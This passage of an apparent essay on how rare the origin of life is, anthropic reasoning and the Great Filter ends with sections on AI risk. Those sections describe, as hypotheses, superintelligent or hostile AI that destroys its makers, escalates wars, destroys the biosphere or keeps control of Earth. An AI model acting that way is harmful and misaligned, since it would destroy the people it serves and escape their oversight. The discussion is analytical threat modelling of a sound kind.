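Statisticians conventionally call evidence strong when the ratio exceeds 10 to 1, and LUCA's date raises it above that threshold for the first time. Changing the other inputs makes little difference. If Earth stays habitable for another 1.8 billion years, the ratio rises to about 15. Even if an unknown civilization had arisen on Earth 535 million years ago, at the start of complex animal life, the ratio would still be 10.

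The first of Kipping's two caveats is that the estimate of LUCA's date is recent and may not survive scrutiny. *An estimate of the deepest branches of the tree of life* (2022) describes how much such dates depend on the choice of genes. One set of 381 genes gave 3.6 to 4.2 billion years, while ribosomal genes alone gave about 7 billion, which is older than Earth. If LUCA lived 3.6 billion years ago and no older trace of life held up, the odds would fall to about 3.3 to 1. Older traces may not hold up, since non-biological processes can affect them too, as Westall (2025) warns in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*. Abramov and colleagues' date for the RNA world would raise the odds to about 36 to 1, but they inferred it from LUCA's date and from when the crust had cooled enough, without any trace of life that old. Using it to show that life starts quickly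 would be circular.

The second caveat is that Earth-like conditions may be rare. Life could then be very rare in the universe even if it begins quickly wherever a planet closely resembles the early Earth.

The prior also remains a problem, because the final odds depend on it even though Kipping's ratio is the same for everyone. A person who considered both hypotheses equally likely should now be about 93 per cent confident in a fast origin. Someone persuaded by the estimates from RNA chemistry might have started at 1,000 to 1 against a fast origin and should still favour a slow one by 77 to 1. Kipping's "slow" hypothesis also covers every very low rate. Life on one planet in a thousand and life on one in 10²² predict nearly the same early date, so the date cannot distinguish them.

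### Life on Earth as old evidence

In *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, Whitmire (2025) concedes that life's early start on Earth proves nothing by itself, and argues instead from the fact that life exists here at all. Carter held that, because of the selection effect, this fact favours neither an easy nor a hard origin. Whitmire thinks Carter mishandled old evidence, which is evidence already known before a hypothesis is tested. If a coin has landed heads three times, the heads are now certain, but to judge whether the coin is fair we ask how probable they were before the tosses. Whitmire thinks we should likewise ask how probable life on Earth was before it began.

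His closest analogy is conception. A couple might have an 85 per cent chance of conceiving in a year without contraception and a 1 per cent chance with it. If you start by assuming your parents were equally likely to have used contraception or not, your existence makes it about 99 per cent probable that they did not.

Whitmire also argues that the typical wait for life is probably either much shorter or much longer than the time a planet stays habitable, because the wait depends on chemistry, habitability depends on the star, and unrelated timescales seldom match. For example, of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides, only 38 have half-lives within a factor of ten of one year. Life on Earth was almost certain in advance if the wait is much shorter, but had less than a one in ten chance if it is much longer. Given that life did arise here, and with equal priors, the probability that life begins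 easily is above 91 per cent.

Whitmire is right that old evidence can count, but his calculation treats Earth as a planet picked beforehand, on which life then happened to appear. In fact, we are discussing Earth because life appeared here. If there were 10²¹ habitable planets and life began on only one in 10¹², about a billion would have life. Any observers on those planets who repeated Whitmire's calculation would wrongly conclude that life begins easily.

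The conception analogy makes this problem easy to miss because couples with and without contraception live side by side, and most children come from couples without it. The laws of chemistry are the same everywhere, so there is no such mixture of universes. Whitmire's second version, in which conception is either easy or hard for humans in general, is closer to the case of life, but anyone who accepts Carter's objection will raise it there too.

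Whitmire's method also gives our existence too much weight as evidence. If a hard origin means that life had one chance in 10¹² of beginning, our existence would favour an easy origin by 10¹² to 1, and hardly any discovery in chemistry could outweigh that. The self-indication assumption, a disputed rule that treats our existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers, gives similar results.

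### Why very low rates survive

*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, October 2026) sets out the selection effect explicitly, using an imagined reasoner called Alice. If Alice considers only the fact that someone with her exact memories exists, she will favour universes full of life, because each extra observer is another chance for her to exist. Starting from a prior that gives equal weight to each factor of ten, she would become 99.9 per cent sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand, even if she had spent her whole life in a cell and knew nothing of astronomy.

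Brewer and colleagues think this conclusion is wrong. They add a second term, the chance that Alice is the observer doing the reasoning, out of all who exist. With M observers, the first term grows in proportion to M and the second shrinks as 1/M, so they cancel. This leaves only the probability that at least one observer exists somewhere. With N suitable planets, that rules out only chances per planet below about 1/N.

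They then include the dates. Let λ be the rate at which life begins on a habitable planet, T the length of the habitable period, t_now the planet's present age, and t_a its age when life began. The probability of Alice's evidence is proportional to the product of three factors:

1. 1 − e^(−NλT)
2. (1 − e^(−λ t_now)) / (1 − e^(−λT))
3. λe^(−λ t_a) / (1 − e^(−λ t_now))

The first factor is the chance that life begins on at least one of the N planets. This chance is close to 1 unless life begins so rarely that the universe would probably contain no life.

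The second is the chance that life had begun by the planet's present age, given that it begins at some point in the habitable period. For very low rates, this chance approaches t_now/T, which is about 0.45 if T is 10 billion years.

The third factor measures how probable the early date t_a was, given that life began before now. At very low rates, all dates up to the present are equally likely, so the factor levels off at 1/t_now instead of falling to zero. The early start therefore doesn't rule out very low rates. A rate of one origin per trillion years and a rate a billion times lower explain the early date equally well.

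Brewer and colleagues use a delay, t_a, of 0.5 billion years. The best-fitting rate is then about two origins per billion years, which makes the dates only about seven times more probable than a very low rate does. With the delay of 0.2 billion years implied by LUCA's date, the advantage grows to about 18. Both figures are similar in size to Kipping's 13, so Brewer and colleagues largely agree with him about the strength of the evidence. Their conclusions differ because he compares the evidence with a conventional threshold, while they ask which rates it rules out. Their derivation assumes that every planet with life has the same number of observers, however early life began there, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic.

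### Are there hard steps at all?

All these calculations use simple models of what happened between the first microbes and us. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) extended the analysis to four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sex and intelligence. Its prior gave equal weight to each factor of ten in the expected waiting times, up to 10¹⁹ years. This prior alone implied an 18 per cent probability that a planet like Earth has a better than 1 per cent chance of completing all four transitions in time. Adding the dates of the transitions on Earth reduced that 18 per cent to 0.03 per cent.

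This result depends strongly on the upper limit set for the expected wait for each transition. In a version with three transitions, a limit of 40 billion years would be enough to leave a 10 per cent probability that the chance of success exceeds one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a limit unrealistically low.

Their result concerns the whole sequence of steps, and the origin of life need not be one of the hard ones. When they allowed life to begin at any time in the first 900 million years, the dates fitted both a common and a rare origin. But additional hard steps weaken Kipping's argument. When more steps must fit into the same period, the first is likely to fall earlier, so an early origin is less surprising. With *n* hard steps, including the origin of life, the odds for a fast origin become roughly T/(*n*t). For four steps and LUCA's date, that is 6.5 to 1 instead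 of 13 to 1.

Mills and colleagues doubt that hard steps exist. They point out that the usual candidates, events that seem to have happened only once, weren't necessarily improbable. Other lineages may have made the same step and died out without leaving fossils, or the first to succeed may have occupied all the available space. Life may also have ended the conditions for its own origin, since photosynthesis added oxygen to the air and the original chemistry probably needed air without it.

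Mills and colleagues offer another explanation of why humans appeared so late. People need at least about half of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, when 91 per cent of Earth's history was over. Complex cells probably could not have evolved before about 2.2 billion years ago, also for lack of oxygen. Carter had written that it was hard to think of a reason for our arrival to be delayed, and slow environmental change is one. Mills and colleagues present their explanation as a testable alternative to his model and do not claim to have refuted it.

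Their alternative makes intelligence look less improbable, but the selection effect still weakens the argument from life's early start. The effect occurs whenever observers take a long time to evolve from microbes, whatever the reason. If oxygen and other conditions always take 4.2 billion years to develop after life begins, observers can appear within a 5.3-billion-year period only if life begins in the first 1.1 billion years. Even if life's origin were extremely rare, it would fall within the first 0.2 billion years on almost one in five planets with observers. The odds for a fast origin would then be only about 5 to 1.

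Watson combines the two views by adding waiting periods, totalling about 1.5 billion years, to the hard-steps model. During these periods the environment changes and no further step can occur. This lowers the best fit from four hard steps to two or three, including the appearance of humans. His candidates for the others are complex cells and oxygen-producing photosynthesis. He sees no compelling evidence that the origin of life is a hard step, so microbes could be common on other planets, with most of the improbability in later evolution.

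Telescopes may be able to test this. If Watson is right, they may find atmospheres like the early Earth's, altered by simple microbes, but almost certainly none that photosynthesis has made rich in oxygen. If there are no hard steps, most planets where life begins should develop oxygen-rich atmospheres, provided they stay habitable long enough. Oxygen together with methane would be much stronger evidence of life than oxygen alone. Some lifeless processes also produce oxygen, but the two gases react with each other, so something must keep replacing them.

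## What a rare origin of life would mean for human survival and AI risk

Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, argued that finding life beyond Earth would be bad news, and wrote that "dead rocks and lifeless sands" would lift his spirit. If life had begun on Mars independently of life on Earth, abiogenesis would have to be common across the galaxy, and a late filter would become more likely. Fossils of complex animals would be worse news than microbes, because they would make more of the steps in our past unlikely to be the filter.

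Bostrom, much like Hart, argued that a late filter must stop virtually every civilization. Asteroid impacts would not qualify because some civilizations would be lucky and escape them. Nor would a social collapse lasting a thousand years, since many planets are far older than Earth and their inhabitants would have had time to recover. He thought the most likely candidate was a technology that nearly every advanced civilization discovers and almost none survives. The possible catastrophes he listed included nuclear war, engineered germs and superintelligent AI with destructive goals.

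A late filter does not have to mean extinction. Travel between stars may be infeasible, in which case humanity could still last for a very long time around one star.

### What the silence implies about extinction

How strongly the empty sky supports a late filter depends on how unlikely an early one seemed beforehand. The table shows this with invented numbers for two people, one who takes rare abiogenesis and other rare steps seriously and one who hardly does. Both think there is a 5 per cent chance that civilizations are common but nearly always fail. The empty sky rules out the last row for both.

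| Hypothesis | Open to rare steps: before | After | Sure that life is common: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilizations like ours are extremely rare | 45% | 90% | 1% | 17% |
| They are common, but almost none expands | 5% | 10% | 5% | 83% |
| They are common, and many expand visibly | 50% | 0% | 94% | 0% |

Bostrom's Mars argument works in the same way. Suppose the first person's 90 per cent consists of 60 points for a rare origin of life and 30 for later steps in our past. If finding life that began independently on Mars ruled out a rare origin, the chance of a late filter would rise from 10 to 25 per cent. Finding Mars sterile would change the estimates much less, because Mars would probably be lifeless even if life began on one suitable planet in a hundred.

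### Sandberg, Drexler and Ord

So it matters how plausible a rare origin of life was before anyone searched the sky for other civilizations. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) studied this with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the number of years a civilization stays detectable. Most people enter a single best guess for each factor, but Sandberg and colleagues entered the whole range of values they thought current knowledge allows.

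A toy example in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" shows why uncertainty about each factor matters. Suppose nine factors determine whether a star has a civilization, and each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. With a best guess of 0.1 for each, the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilizations on average, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if you draw each factor at random from its range, 21 per cent of galaxies are empty, because a few low draws can make the product tiny.

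For abiogenesis, they wrote the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins as

f = 1 − e^(−λVt)

where V is the volume of suitable chemical mixture on the planet, t is the time available, and λ is the rate at which life begins per unit of volume and time. They allowed three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) for t and at least 20 for V, since the reactions may need a thin film of material in an unusual place. The rate λ is far more uncertain, because it depends as steeply on the size of the first working molecule as in Totani's model. They settled on 200 orders of magnitude for all three together. In the calculation, this became a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

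"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" estimated N, the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy, and found a mean of 27 million but a median of only 0.32. Before accounting for our failure to detect other civilizations, it put the chance that we are alone at 52 per cent for the galaxy and 38 per cent for the observable universe. Accounting for that failure raises the first figure to between 53 and 99.6 per cent and the second to between 39 and 85 per cent. Radio surveys of nearby stars barely change either figure. The high values come from the observation that no civilization has settled our part of the galaxy.

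That observation lowers the median estimate of the fraction of habitable planets with life from 0.64 to 3 × 10⁻³⁸, but leaves the median estimate of a civilization's lifetime at about a million years. It mainly lowers the estimate for the origin of life because that is the factor that could most easily be tiny. Sandberg and colleagues concluded that the silence provides "only very weak evidence" about whether we will soon go extinct.

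The 38 per cent depends heavily on the assumed width of the bell curve. With a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, the curve puts about a third of its probability below one origin per 10²² planets. With a standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude, that share would be about five in a million. No measurement supports the figure of 50. Part of the case for it is an analogy with proteins. A moderate-sized protein would need more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe to fold by random search, but real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected ones that do. Nobody knows whether early chemistry had a shortcut of its own.

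Their conclusion that the silence is little evidence of our coming extinction rests on much weaker assumptions. It holds unless the uncertainty about the steps in our past shrinks below seven orders of magnitude, or the chance that a civilization becomes detectable is just as uncertain. Finding life on Mars that arose independently could shrink the uncertainty that far, because in the main version of the model the chance that intelligence evolves on a living planet varies by only three orders of magnitude. The silence would then start to count as evidence against our survival, as Bostrom feared.

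### Grace's argument that the filter is ahead

The self-indication assumption (SIA), which favours hypotheses with more observers in our situation, leads to a much gloomier view. Katja Grace's *SIA doomsday* (2010) pointed out that a late filter lets far more civilizations reach our stage than an early one does. Its example has three possible worlds of three planets, with one planet in each eventually colonizing space. If the filter comes before life or before intelligence, only one planet reaches our stage. If it comes afterwards, all three do, so SIA makes the late filter three times as probable as either alternative.

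If one planet in the observable universe reaches our stage under an early filter and 10²² do under a late one, SIA multiplies the odds of a late filter by 10²². Someone who started at a trillion to one against a late filter would end up at ten billion to one in favour. Hanson already accepted SIA, which blocks an older argument for doom based on population growth. In *Very Bad News* he also accepted Grace's argument and wrote that he had drastically raised his estimate of existential risk.

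The existence of people on Earth in particular favours a late filter over an early one by four to one in a simple example, even if we ignore people on other planets. Suppose there are four planets, one of which is Earth. If an early filter leaves life on only one of them, the chance that it is Earth is one in four. If the filter is late and all four have life, Earth certainly does. A blogger objected in *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* that no one on another planet could have our exact memories, so the number of people there makes no difference, but later withdrew the objection.

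Stuart Armstrong at first saw no flaw in Grace's argument, but later replied to it in *SIA won't doom you*. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, so he thought SIA should count only civilizations that reach our stage at about the present time. It would then also favour universes in which life starts late everywhere, many civilizations are now at our stage, and nothing is going to stop them. Armstrong also gave examples in which early-filter worlds vary in population as much as late-filter worlds do, and SIA leaves the odds unchanged. A defender of Grace's argument answered in the comments that SIA still favours a late filter among worlds of any given size, and that a filter that has worked until now probably hasn't moved recently. Armstrong still expected SIA to raise the chance of doom slightly. If the defender is right, whether Grace's argument holds depends on whether SIA is correct.

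*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) describes a different problem, which arises if computer simulations of brains can be conscious. A civilization that survived and spread could then run enormous numbers of simulated people with experiences like ours. They would far outnumber the people on unsimulated planets, so SIA would favour the hypothesis that we are simulated and that some civilization outside the simulation got through the filter. This removes support for a late filter in the unsimulated world. This is not very comforting, though, because whoever runs our simulation could switch it off.

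The simplest reply is to reject SIA. Shulman and Bostrom imagined evidence that made it a trillion trillion times less probable that intelligence evolves easily than that its evolution is extremely hard. Even then, a follower of SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it evolves easily. SIA also makes it certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, if there was any chance of this to begin with. Ćirković examined several arguments for SIA in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* and found no compelling reason to accept it. In Brewer, Lewis and Goodman's approach, the number of observers cancels out, and Grace's argument loses its force.

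Rejecting SIA may not remove the worry completely. In her thesis, Grace tested three rival principles for this kind of reasoning (abstract in *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric*, 2015). She found that all three can raise the estimated risk of extinction, though one does so only under some assumptions.

### Could AI be the filter?

If civilizations usually built a superintelligent AI that destroyed them and then spread through space in search of energy and materials, those AIs would be as conspicuous as any other colonizers. Gregory Lewis therefore argues in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI) that the more of the filter someone places in our future, the less of it they should attribute to this kind of AI. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks such an AI is the main threat to humanity should suspect that most of the filter is in our past.

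An expanding AI cannot explain why expansion is rare, because it has itself passed the whole filter. This holds even if, as some commenters objected, an AI expanding at nearly the speed of light would stay hidden until just before it arrived, like the loud civilizations in Hanson and colleagues' model. The "deadly probes" scenario, which Wilman and colleagues discuss, is harder to dismiss. In it, stealthy self-copying machines spread through a galaxy and destroy young civilizations. No astronomical observations rule this out, but it requires the machines to stay hidden everywhere and to have left Earth alone so far.

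An AI that destroyed its makers and never spread into space could explain why we see no signs of other civilizations. Its goals might require few resources, or it might perish along with its makers. *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (Bailey, 2023) raised the general possibility, and *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) developed it. Garrett argues that AI advances much faster than space travel, so a civilization will face superintelligence before it has self-sufficient settlements on other planets. Even weaker AI could be fatal if armies gave it control of weapons and it escalated a conflict into nuclear war. He inferred that civilizations last only about 100 to 200 years after they begin using radio.

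He then put this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation, using 0.1 for the astronomical factors and an optimistic 0.1 for the combined chances of life, intelligence and technology. This gives N = 0.01 × L, or one or two radio-using civilizations in the galaxy at any time, which our surveys would probably miss.

Garrett's proposal explains the lack of radio signals but not the lack of colonization. His figures imply one new civilization every century, or about 50 million over the past five billion years. If even one in a million had escaped disaster, or had left behind an AI that expanded, some 50 colonizers would have had time to fill the galaxy. Garrett remarked that machine civilizations would be especially well suited to space travel. His proposal therefore works only if the AIs die out or stay at home almost without exception, and he gave little reason to expect that. Wilman and colleagues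 likewise called the implications for the Fermi paradox "less clear-cut" than the danger to humanity.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) similarly argues that once a civilization has AI and self-sustaining industry in space, its failure to send out at least quiet probes or archives becomes hard to explain. Even an AI with no interest in conquest or prestige would have reason to send them if it wanted to preserve knowledge or study rare biospheres.

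AI is thus a poor candidate for the Great Filter, but it can still be very dangerous. A technology that killed nine civilizations in ten would be a catastrophe for nearly everyone who built it, yet it would hardly change how the sky looks. If abiogenesis is rare enough, no other civilization within view has ever faced advanced AI, so the sky would look the same whether our chance of surviving it were 99 per cent or 1 per cent. A rare origin of life therefore removes one reason to expect a catastrophe, but it is not evidence that AI is safe. That evidence has to come from studying AI systems and the people who control them.

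### Whether intelligence was hard to evolve

Where the filter lies also affects an old argument about how hard it is to build AI. The argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce something comparable. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that an observation selection effect weakens this argument, since we would find intelligence in our own past even if it evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life.

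But the lucky step may have been the origin of life rather than the evolution of intelligence. In that case, our apparent solitude is no sign that intelligence was hard to evolve, and brains may have followed fairly easily. Shulman and Bostrom found some independent evidence for this in animals outside our own line of descent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately. Crows and elephants are further examples. The selection effect does not explain these cases. The evidence is limited because all these animals inherited nervous systems that evolved only once, and that step may have been the lucky one.

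Present AI systems provide much more direct evidence that powerful AI is feasible, so the case for its feasibility no longer depends on how life began or on inferences from the evolution of intelligence in octopuses. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that repeating the evolution of nervous systems on a computer within a year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, when the fastest machine of the time could perform 10¹⁶. Engineers have since built systems that write complex software and prove new theorems without repeating evolution.

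### The stakes if we are alone

If other civilizations exist within reach, some of them may eventually settle the galaxies that humanity leaves empty. But if abiogenesis is so rare that we are alone, human extinction might permanently leave every galaxy we could have reached without intelligent life. Bostrom noted that even if civilizations exist beyond the observable universe, the expansion of space will keep them permanently out of contact with us.

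Even if the origin of life was the rare step, human extinction would not necessarily leave the reachable universe without intelligence. If a pandemic killed every human but spared other animals, life on Earth would not have to start again. Complex life might have another 0.9 billion years here, perhaps enough for intelligence to evolve again. A hostile AI could prevent this by destroying the biosphere or keeping control of the planet. It could also spread through space in our place, and the reachable universe would then contain intelligence, though possibly nothing that was conscious or that we would recognize as worthwhile.
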